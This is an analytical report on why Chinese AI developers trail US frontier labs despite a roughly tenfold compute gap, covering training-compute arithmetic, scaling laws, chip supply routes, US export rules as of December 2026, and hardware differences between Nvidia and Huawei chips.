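# Compute and training data in China's effort to catch up with US frontier AI labs

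## What compute and data do in training a large model

The largest US AI developers have about ten times as much compute (computing power used for AI) as the largest Chinese ones. Yet the best Chinese models have trailed the best US models by only seven months on average since 2023, on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Such a short lag is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which describes compute as the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and efficiency as unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage. Either compute matters less than the paper claims, or Chinese developers have found substitutes for part of it, or the tenfold figure measures something other than the compute that goes into a model.

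The US side of the comparison consists mainly of the "frontier labs" OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Chinese side has more companies. Epoch AI picked six of the most notable for a study of job postings, and the same six matter most here. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has an AI research team called Seed. Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud company with its own models. The other four are smaller. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad) grew out of Tsinghua University (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). Moonshot makes the Kimi models and has Alibaba among its backers (Fortune, 2026). MiniMax and Zhipu sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts, so outsiders know more about their spending than about any other Chinese lab's.

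### The stages of training

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets their values. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, developers feed the model a huge amount of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the model has learned a great deal about language, facts and code, but it still mainly continues whatever text it is given.

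Post-training turns a pre-trained model into something people can use. Developers train it on worked examples of good answers, then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds that succeed. Unlike pre-training, which uses data that exist before the run starts, reinforcement learning has the model produce much of its own data during the run, and each attempt uses compute.

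### What developers use compute for

The final training run for a released model uses only a small part of a developer's compute. Developers first test ideas in smaller experiments, and they also use existing models to write new training data. After the final run, the model needs compute to answer users, which the industry calls inference. All four uses run on much the same chips. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak demand.

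In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) took the research spending of MiniMax and Zhipu from the companies' share prospectuses and estimated what the final training runs for their released models would have cost at market prices. They then compared the result with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
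|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share is uncertain. About 40% of it comes from a rough guess about one video model, and without that model's family the share drops to around 12%. The remainder combines experiments and data generation because companies rarely disclose a finer breakdown. The table's shares are based on dollars spent. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the final run's share of the calculations performed is probably somewhat larger than its share of spending.

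The share of compute that goes to serving users, or inference, varies widely between companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and inference. A separate Epoch AI breakdown shows that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference, or 40% of the total. Inference made up about 21% at MiniMax over the first three quarters of 2025 and about 5% at Zhipu over the first half. These two companies had few customers, which left more of their chips for research. ByteDance doesn't have that advantage, because its chatbot Doubao is very widely used. Nobody outside the companies seems to know the split well. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), a Chinese account of a visit by US specialists to 14 Chinese AI organisations, puts inference at more than half of all Chinese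 AI compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up estimated demand by workload, lists training as the largest single category.

### The cost of one training run

The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A simple approximation, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also uses, gives the total:

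C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameter afterwards takes about four.

Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the model. N then counts only the active parameters, those used for a given token, so a model's total size can be a misleading guide to its training compute. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, its 2.8 trillion parameters made it by far the largest model with downloadable weights (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*), but its training compute depended on the much smaller number of active parameters.

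For a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The following estimates of time and cost use Denain and Wu's assumptions. Nvidia's H800, a version of its H100 chip altered for sale in China, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and pre-training achieves perhaps 15% to 35% of that peak. At 25%, a cluster of 10,000 H800s would need about 56 days. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the run would cost between $20 million and $40 million. Even MiniMax could have paid for one run of this size out of its research budget.

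### Dividing a budget between model size and data

Under this rule, a developer can use the same C to train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) tested which combination predicted text best at each level of compute, using more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. It found that, for the models of the time, the number of tokens should double whenever model size doubles. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, while well-known models such as GPT-3 had been trained on only one or two.

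They tested the result by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an earlier one, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and was trained on four times as much data. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, including by more than seven points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

The mathematics behind the equal split is short. Hoffmann and colleagues described a model's loss, meaning its average error in predicting tokens, with the formula

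L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that no model could avoid. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. Substituting D = C / 6N and finding the N with the lowest loss gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

The fitted α and β are nearly equal, so model size and data each grow roughly with the square root of compute, and the ratio between them stays nearly constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats the derivation and notes that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter follows if α is about 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times A.

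The tenfold compute gap can now go into the formula. A developer with a tenth of the compute for a run should train a model smaller by the square root of ten, about 3.2 times, on 3.2 times fewer tokens. The factor of 3.2 does not depend on the ratio of 20. It holds for any ratio, provided both developers use the same one:

| Compute for the run | At 20 tokens per parameter | At 200 tokens per parameter |
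|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 316 billion parameters, 6.3 trillion tokens | 100 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens |
| 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 32 billion parameters, 6.3 trillion tokens |

A shortage of compute also limits how much data a developer can use. If a developer has a hundred trillion tokens but only enough compute to train on six trillion, the extra data helps only by giving it more to choose from.

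The loss formula also gives a rough estimate of the shortage's effect. A tenfold cut in compute, split evenly between model size and data, divides each by about 3.2. With α and β both at 0.35, this multiplies each of the two reducible terms by about 1.5, so the reducible part of the loss rises by only about half. How much a user would notice is harder to say, because the loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it performs tasks.

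### How practice has moved away from the 2022 result

Hoffmann and colleagues minimised the cost of training alone. A developer with many users also pays for every token the finished model writes, and that cost rises with the number of active parameters. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds this inference cost to the scaling law and shows that, with enough requests, training a smaller model for longer than the 2022 ratio suggests lowers the total cost.

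Meta's Llama 3 is the standard example. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) reports that Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens, whereas the 2022 law would have given around 200 billion. By the 6ND rule, that run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than Chinchilla's, but the model is roughly one-ninth the size and needs about one-ninth as much compute to generate each token.

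The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the quality of the data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which better data required fewer tokens per parameter. Even so, the amount of training data has kept growing. ByteDance's Seed team estimates that the leading labs abroad may now pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips*. If this competitor's guess is right, pre-training a model with 100 billion active parameters would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times as much as the run in the example above.

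Reinforcement learning departs further from the 2022 law, which does not cover it at all. The compute it needs depends on how many attempts the model makes and how long each one runs. Writing out attempts also uses chips less fully than pre-training does, so the same number of FLOP takes more chip-hours. Developers use it anyway because it makes models more capable. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without such reasoning. The factor of 3.2 is therefore a fair guide to pre-training but a poor one for the later stages, where a developer short of compute has to make do with fewer or shorter attempts.

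### National chips, a developer's access and a single run

Public debate about Chinese compute often confuses three quantities: the chips in a country, the compute one developer can use, and the FLOP used in one training run.

Policy debates most often use national totals of compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put US capacity at roughly ten times China's, and Huxiu's account a year later put deployable Chinese compute at an eighth of the US total. These totals help show how widely a country can use AI, but they are a poor guide to what any one company can train, because most of a country's chips are used for other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading US developers together probably used less than half. Compute may be spread even more thinly among developers in China because,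 as Gul points out, dozens of companies there train competitive models, including the food-delivery firm Meituan.

A developer's compute access is all the computing power it can use, whether it owns or rents the chips and whether they are at home or abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. If a Chinese company rents chips in another country, its access grows, but a count of chips inside China would miss them. Access limits how many experiments a developer can run, how much data it can generate and how many users it can serve. The tenfold gap at the start of this section refers to compute access.

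The FLOP in a single run add up over weeks or months, so a smaller developer can partly make up for having less compute by devoting a larger share of it to that run. RAND compares compute to factory equipment: a firm with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, though it will make fewer kinds of product and fewer of each. If one developer has ten times the research compute of another and uses a tenth of it for final runs, the smaller developer could match those runs by giving up everything else. With the shares that Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax, a tenfold gap in research compute would shrink to about eightfold in final runs for Zhipu and fourfold for MiniMax, though the MiniMax figure depends on its doubtful video model. The gap between DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in early 2025, and OpenAI's o1 was apparently the full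 tenfold. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

A developer with fewer chips can also train for longer, but the example run of 56 days on 10,000 chips would take a year and a half on 1,000, and the result would be out of date by then. Concentrating chips on one run avoids that delay but takes them away from the experiments that would show which run is worth doing. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100s or their equivalent could carry out dozens of runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so it can try many approaches even if most of them turn out to be wrong.

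## How much compute Chinese developers have, and how they get it

The tenfold figure comes from a December 2026 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan, who research compute and export policy. They compared the five developers with the most compute in each country. On average, each US developer can use 1.37 million "B300 equivalents" and each Chinese developer 130,000, a ratio of about 10 to 1. They put an 80% chance on the true ratio being between 6 and 18.

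A B300 equivalent is the computing power of one B300, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Pilz and Khan measure computing power by dense 8-bit throughput, the number of operations a chip can do per second on numbers stored in eight bits, without the speed-up some chips get from skipping zeros. By Nvidia's specifications, one B300 equals a little over two H100s on this measure. The unit makes it possible to add up old and new chips from different makers, but it reflects only one aspect of their performance.

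| Developer | B300 equivalents | OpenAI has this many times as much |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.8 million | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1.8 million | 1 |
| Average of the top five US developers | 1.37 million | 1.3 |
| ByteDance (Seed) | 350,000 | 5 |
| Average of the top five Chinese developers | 130,000 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | 51 |

The Chinese average depends heavily on ByteDance, whose Seed team has more than half of the five Chinese developers' roughly 650,000 B300 equivalents. The other four average about 75,000, one-eighteenth of the average for the US developers in the group. The tenfold gap between the US and Chinese averages is therefore a poor description of most pairs of companies, since it understates DeepSeek's shortage and overstates ByteDance's.

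Even DeepSeek's 35,000 B300 equivalents are equal to about 80,000 H100s, eight times as many as in the earlier 56-day example. A developer this far behind can still train a large model, but it has much less compute left for other work.

In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the US advantage in compute at one to two orders of magnitude (10 to 100 times). Pilz and Khan's average is at the very bottom of that range, and their interval covers only its lowest part. Lin's range does fit a comparison of OpenAI with DeepSeek well. The two estimates don't conflict much, because Lin was giving a rough impression rather than counting chips.

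Pilz and Khan argue for tighter export controls. A large gap helps their case because it suggests that existing controls have worked and that the US has a lead worth protecting, so their figures are worth comparing with others. Huxiu's account, from the Chinese side, put deployable Chinese compute at an eighth of the US total. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by the China analyst Dan Wang, gives the US roughly seven times China's capacity. Both are national totals, so neither can confirm the figure for the top five developers, but they make it unlikely that the gap is far smaller than Pilz and Khan think.

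### Three other ratios

Pilz and Khan also compare the two countries as a whole. They put the US-to-China ratio at 11 to 1 if chips are counted by location, and 8.1 to 1 if they are counted by the home country of the company that uses them.

The difference comes mostly from chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which only the count by user includes in China's total. Pilz and Khan estimate that cloud rental abroad provides about a third of Chinese access to compute. If that share holds for the country as a whole, Chinese companies have one chip abroad for every two at home. Counting the chips abroad would then raise China's total by half, which alone would reduce the ratio from 11 to about 7.3. The ratio is 8.1 and not lower probably because US companies also use data centres abroad.

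The same arithmetic helps to reconcile Pilz and Khan's estimate with a separate one in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026. Rhodium compares the compute installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. It expects a gap of six to seven times in 2027 unless the US enforces its controls more strictly. Pilz and Khan's numbers would give the 7.3 above if counted the same way, so the two estimates are closer than the figures of 11 and 6 suggest.

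For the top five developers, the ratio falls to 6.2 to 1 when measured by memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can move data between its memory and its processor. The likely reason is that Chinese companies own chips such as Nvidia's H20, which has slow processing but fast memory. Nvidia designed it that way for China because US rules long focused on processing speed. The H20 has only 6% or 7% of a B300's 8-bit throughput but half of its memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model writes out its answers, so the tenfold figure probably overstates the Chinese disadvantage for that work.

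### Nvidia chips bought legally

The US first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times since. After each of the early rounds, Nvidia sold a weaker chip that complied, first the H800 and then the H20, to Chinese customers, who stockpiled it before the next restriction. Those chips are still part of the compute available to Chinese developers.

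In January 2026 the US reopened the legal route for China to buy a much better chip, Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips of this class and began to judge applications case by case, with conditions attached (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The H200 came out in 2024 and is the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. IFP, a US think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 still ran mainly on Hopper chips.

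An H200 counts as roughly 0.4 of a B300, so a shipment of 100,000 H200s would add about 40,000 B300 equivalents, more than Pilz and Khan estimate DeepSeek has in total. But a US licence does not guarantee a sale, because Beijing, according to Rhodium, is trying to forgo US chips to push the country towards self-reliance.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates rely on inference. SemiAnalysis, a consultancy that tracks the semiconductor supply chain, compares the chips that leave factories with those that turn up in known data centres. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power.

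Nanos and colleagues take part of their evidence from public trade data. China records imports by the country that made the goods, while Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to. If a server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, China records it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan records it as an export to Malaysia. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some mismatch is normal in trade data, and the customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may export, so Nanos and colleagues also look at prices. Servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian data average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far too much for ordinary machines and about right for servers full of AI chips.

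They find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be around 220,000 chips. The 1.5-gigawatt figure implies a larger number. An AI chip with its share of cooling and networking needs roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts could run between 750,000 and a million chips. Depending on their generation, these would be equivalent to somewhere between 400,000 and 750,000 B300s.

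For comparison, Pilz and Khan estimate that the top five Chinese developers have about 650,000 from all sources. If SemiAnalysis is right, either many smuggled chips go to other companies, which is plausible because China has dozens of developers and cloud providers, or the top five have more than Pilz and Khan think. The price evidence makes large-scale smuggling hard to doubt, but the total is much less certain because it relies partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

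### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not import an Nvidia chip could often legally rent the same chip through the cloud. US export controls applied to goods that crossed a border, and a cloud customer in Beijing receives only the results of calculations done on a machine in Singapore or Johor. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips this way, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

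The amount of compute Chinese companies rent is also uncertain, though two estimates roughly agree. Pilz and Khan's rented share of one-third means that renting adds about 50% to the compute Chinese companies have at home. King (May 2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that Chinese use of even a modest share of US cloud compute could add more than 60% to China's total. King calculated what was possible, while Pilz and Khan estimated what developers have, but the rough agreement shows that a one-third share doesn't require Chinese companies to have rented an implausible amount.

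A developer that rents chips abroad depends on a foreign provider and on the US government continuing to allow such rentals, and it has to move its data and unreleased models out of China. In return, it gets current chips without waiting for a licence or buying from smugglers.

Some Chinese models also run on US chips that their developers have not rented. Anyone may download the weights of an open model such as Kimi K3 and serve it to customers. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that US cloud infrastructure has in this way helped Chinese models spread. The developer earns little or nothing from those customers, but it doesn't need its own compute to serve them. None of the estimates of compute access above include this use.

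### Chinese-made chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, sold as Ascend. It trails Nvidia in both the performance of each chip and the number it can produce, and these gaps multiply into a larger gap in total compute. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, September 2026) estimated that Huawei would produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. One cause is manufacturing. Epoch AI, where Somala and Bye work, points out that Nvidia can use denser production processes that are unavailable to Huawei.

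The Hudson Institute, a think tank that favours strict controls, estimates an even wider gap: 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents from Huawei in 2026, against roughly 6.89 million on the US side, or 43 to 111 times as many. These estimates differ largely because outsiders know so little about Huawei's output. Even the low end of Hudson's range for Huawei is almost twice DeepSeek's estimated compute, and the high end is about a quarter of what the top five Chinese developers have together. Huawei's production can therefore matter a good deal to Chinese companies, even though it is very small compared with Nvidia's. ByteDance already trains models on Chinese chips, according to Yicai Global.

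Huawei has built an AI data centre with Ascend chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China has the buildings and electricity for many more AI chips than it can get. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the combined capacity of more than 1,000 Chinese data centres mapped by SemiAnalysis at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the US. That is a 2.3-fold gap, whereas Pilz and Khan find an 11-fold gap for the chips in each country. If power were the bottleneck, the two ratios should be much closer, though the comparison is loose because much of the capacity in both countries serves ordinary computing. ByteDance, the largest tenant, leases nearly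 5 gigawatts, about a fifth of the Chinese total, while 350,000 B300 chips would need less than one gigawatt.

### US export rules in December 2026

Companies headquartered in China need a US licence to obtain advanced AI chips, wherever they install them, and officials consider applications for the H200 class case by case. Since 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has also required a licence for chips going to data centres abroad that supply Chinese-headquartered companies with a "significant" volume of compute. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Data centres that already served such customers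 above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, from which BIS sees a high risk of smuggling, unless the buyer belongs to a US-headquartered company and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The rule also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

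The threshold is low, equivalent to about 760 H100s or roughly 1% of DeepSeek's estimated compute. A developer cannot easily avoid it by using several sites, because data centres networked to work as one are counted together. Splitting as much compute as DeepSeek has into sites below the threshold would take more than a hundred unconnected sites, which would be useless for a large training run.

If Chinese developers lost all their rented compute and replaced none of it, Pilz and Khan's ratio would rise from about 10 to 1 to nearly 16 to 1. Rhodium models a broader crackdown that also stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, and finds that it would widen the 2027 gap from six times to twelve. Neither outcome is certain, because BIS may grant licences and will have trouble checking whether chips that ByteDance rents for recommending videos are also training its chatbots. The rule also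 covers only data centres outside the US. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may still legally build one inside the US and use it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to cloud services, could close this loophole. It passed the House but faces resistance from industry and foreign governments, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May.

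Suppliers have reacted before the deadline. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues collected, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. On 23 November the Commerce Department also added Megaspeed to its list of companies that US exporters may not supply without a licence. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation for supplying US compute to Chinese customers.

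### Export controls and money

Chinese developers might have less compute because the US won't let them buy more or because they can't afford more. Brookings, a US think tank, cites both limits. They need different remedies, since a change in US policy would do little for a company short of money.

The budgets of the largest Chinese and American companies differ by about as much as their compute. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) for 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. That is about seven times ByteDance's figure and nine times Alibaba's yearly average. These budgets cover much more than chips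 for the companies' own models. Microsoft and Amazon, for instance, rent a great deal of compute to other developers.

Export controls probably do limit how many chips the biggest Chinese companies buy, so money probably doesn't explain nearly the whole gap. The controls may also hold down Chinese spending, since a company that cannot buy the chips it wants has less reason to budget for them. ByteDance and Alibaba are large and profitable, and the Hudson Institute notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their major constraint. Executives have an interest in blaming Washington, however. Smuggling is better evidence, because buyers would not take such risks for chips they could simply order.

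Export controls are a less convincing explanation for the smaller developers' shortage of compute. MiniMax and Zhipu could legally rent chips abroad throughout 2025, yet Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute that year than the two combined. On research compute alone, Anthropic's $4.1 billion was more than 11 times their combined $357 million, although the periods do not match exactly. Controls may have raised the prices they paid, but hardly by a factor of ten. MiniMax and Zhipu had few paying customers, while US developers have far larger revenues to spend on compute.

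At $1.50 per hour for an H800, the bottom of the price range in the earlier example, renting the average compute of a top-five US developer for a year would cost about $40 billion, compared with about $4 billion for the Chinese average. If the US government lifted every restriction now, ByteDance could afford to close part of the gap, and Alibaba perhaps a smaller part. Developers the size of MiniMax or Zhipu would first have to find investors or customers willing to pay for more compute.

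## What more advanced chips change in a training run

B300 equivalents measure how fast a developer's chips could calculate at their peak. Training never reaches that peak. How close it gets depends on the chips' memory, the links between them, their reliability and their software, so two developers with equal totals can need very different amounts of time to train the same model. The formula for training time is short:

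T = C / (n × p × u)

T is the time in seconds, C is the run's total FLOP, n is the number of chips, p is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and u is utilisation, the share of the peak that the run achieves. The earlier example, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H800s, took 56 days at a utilisation of 25%. At 10%, it would take 139 days. B300 equivalents account for the number of chips and their peak speed, but not for utilisation.

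### Chip properties and what they limit

The table compares three Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend 910C. Most of its figures come from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). A TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Largest common group with fast links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 TFLOP/s | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s | 8 chips |
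| Nvidia H200 | 989 TFLOP/s | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 8 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 TFLOP/s | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 72 chips |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 TFLOP/s | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 384 chips |

Memory capacity limits how large a model a given number of chips can train. The chips have to hold every parameter, along with the extra values the training algorithm uses to adjust it. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up about 26 TB. That would fill 320 H100s, 200 Ascend 910Cs or 90 B300s, with no room left for the data being processed. A mixture-of-experts model can need a lot of memory even if its training compute is modest, because the chips have to hold all its parameters, not just the active ones.

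Memory bandwidth matters most when a model generates text, because the chip has to read the active parameters from memory for each new token. For a model with 48 billion parameters, all active and stored in one byte each, one reading takes at least 10 milliseconds on an H200, 6 on a B300 and 15 on an Ascend 910C. A reinforcement learning attempt of 100,000 tokens would therefore take at least 17 minutes on an H200, 10 on a B300 and 25 on a 910C. A chip can work on many attempts at once, and several chips can share the reading, but the tokens within each attempt have to be generated in sequence. With slower memory, a developer has to accept shorter attempts or fewer rounds of learning, or use more chips.

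A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so it is split across chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. Slow links between them leave the processors waiting. Nvidia's NVLink connects groups of 8 Hopper or 72 Blackwell chips at high speed, while traffic between groups uses a slower network. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects many more chips, but Blablová and Rahman estimate that its links have less than half of NVLink's bandwidth. The first US export rules restricted chips based partly on link speed, and Nvidia made the H800 legal to sell mainly by slowing its links, leaving its arithmetic about as fast as the H100's.

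Low-precision arithmetic raises p. A chip can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and a B300 triples that speed with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips and the 910C cannot process directly. Shorter numbers also save memory and reduce traffic between chips, but they add rounding errors that can make the model worse. In late 2025 most developers still trained in 16 bits, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), and none was known to have trained a flagship model at the B300's full 4-bit speed.

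Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 has a failure about every 53 minutes. If each failure stops the run and sets it back ten minutes, including the work lost since the last saved copy, a run that would take 30 days without failures takes almost 36. With chips that fail three times as often, it would take 47 days. Some faults are harder to catch because the chip returns a wrong number and keeps running, which can spoil the model without stopping the run.

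Software affects both utilisation and the amount of engineering a run needs. Nvidia's CUDA dates from 2007, and standard machine learning tools support it well. Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, in 2019, and developers often describe it as unstable and poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei sends engineers to large customers to help move their training code from CUDA. They also cite tests by DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, whereas the peak speeds in the table suggest 76%.

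### Hopper and Blackwell compared

The best Nvidia chip that a Chinese developer can now import legally is the H200, a Hopper chip, whereas US developers can buy Blackwell chips such as the B300. By IFP's figures, a B300 server does 2.25 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H200 server but costs only 1.8 times as much to rent. A developer that wants to match a B300 cluster with H200s needs 2.25 times as many servers, and it has to connect and power all of them. IFP's inputs give roughly these costs, with the B300 cluster set at 100:

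| Cost | B300 cluster | H200 cluster of equal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71 | 87 |
| Networking | 19 | 43 |
| Energy | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 145 |

IFP's own calculation, which also includes the added layers of switches in larger clusters, gives an extra cost of about 50%, so Blackwell provides about 1.5 times as much training per dollar. This assumes 8-bit arithmetic. If US developers learn to train in 4 bits at full speed, the advantage grows to about fivefold.

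Inference is harder to compare. Nvidia advertises a 30-fold advantage for Blackwell over the H200, but IFP argues that most of it comes from the choice of test. A factor of 2 comes from running Blackwell in 4 bits and the H200 in 8, another 3.5 from confining the H200 to groups of eight chips, and 2.5 from ignoring Blackwell's higher price. Without these three factors, the advantage is 1.7-fold, and it disappears when users accept slow responses. IFP's lower figures depend partly on being able to link Hopper chips into larger groups, an option Nvidia once offered but no longer appears to sell. For a large mixture-of-experts model at normal commercial speeds on ordinary eight-chip servers, IFP puts Blackwell's advantage at 2.5 to 5 times. This higher range is more relevant to Chinese developers, who mostly build models of this kind.

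IFP opposes selling these chips to China, and its case is stronger if the H200 is nearly as good as a B300. But its training estimate is easy to check because it uses published speeds and rental prices. The comparison dates from December 2025. Nvidia planned to launch its next generation, Vera Rubin, in late 2026, so US developers will soon have a larger advantage over anyone limited to Hopper.

The effect on a Chinese developer allowed only H200s depends on whether money or licences limit its purchases. If money is the limit, a cluster with the same training capacity costs about 50% more than one built with B300s. If licences limit the number of chips, the developer cannot buy extra H200s to compensate, and a run that takes 60 days on B300s takes 135 days on the same number of H200s. Reinforcement learning is probably affected more than pre-training because so much of it is inference. The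 H200 would still improve on the 910C, with 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth.

### Linked systems and the size of a model

Some people argue that total FLOP is the wrong measure, because the size of a developer's groups of tightly linked chips limits the size of its models. A model can respond quickly only if all its parameters fit in the memory of one such group. Eight H200s have about 1.1 TB of memory, enough for roughly one trillion parameters at one byte each. A rack of 72 B300s has 20.7 TB, enough for about 20 trillion. Reinforcement learning also needs fast generation, so a model that is too slow to serve is also too slow to train this way. If larger models are better, a developer with only eight-chip servers will fall behind no matter how many it has.

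Chinese models of around one trillion parameters fitted this argument well, but Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, does not. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.4 TB, more than eight H200s can hold. ByteDance is reportedly planning a model with five trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026). Models this large can run across several servers, with some loss of speed. Kimi K3 is not clear evidence against the argument, because a Chinese developer may have been able to rent Blackwell racks abroad.

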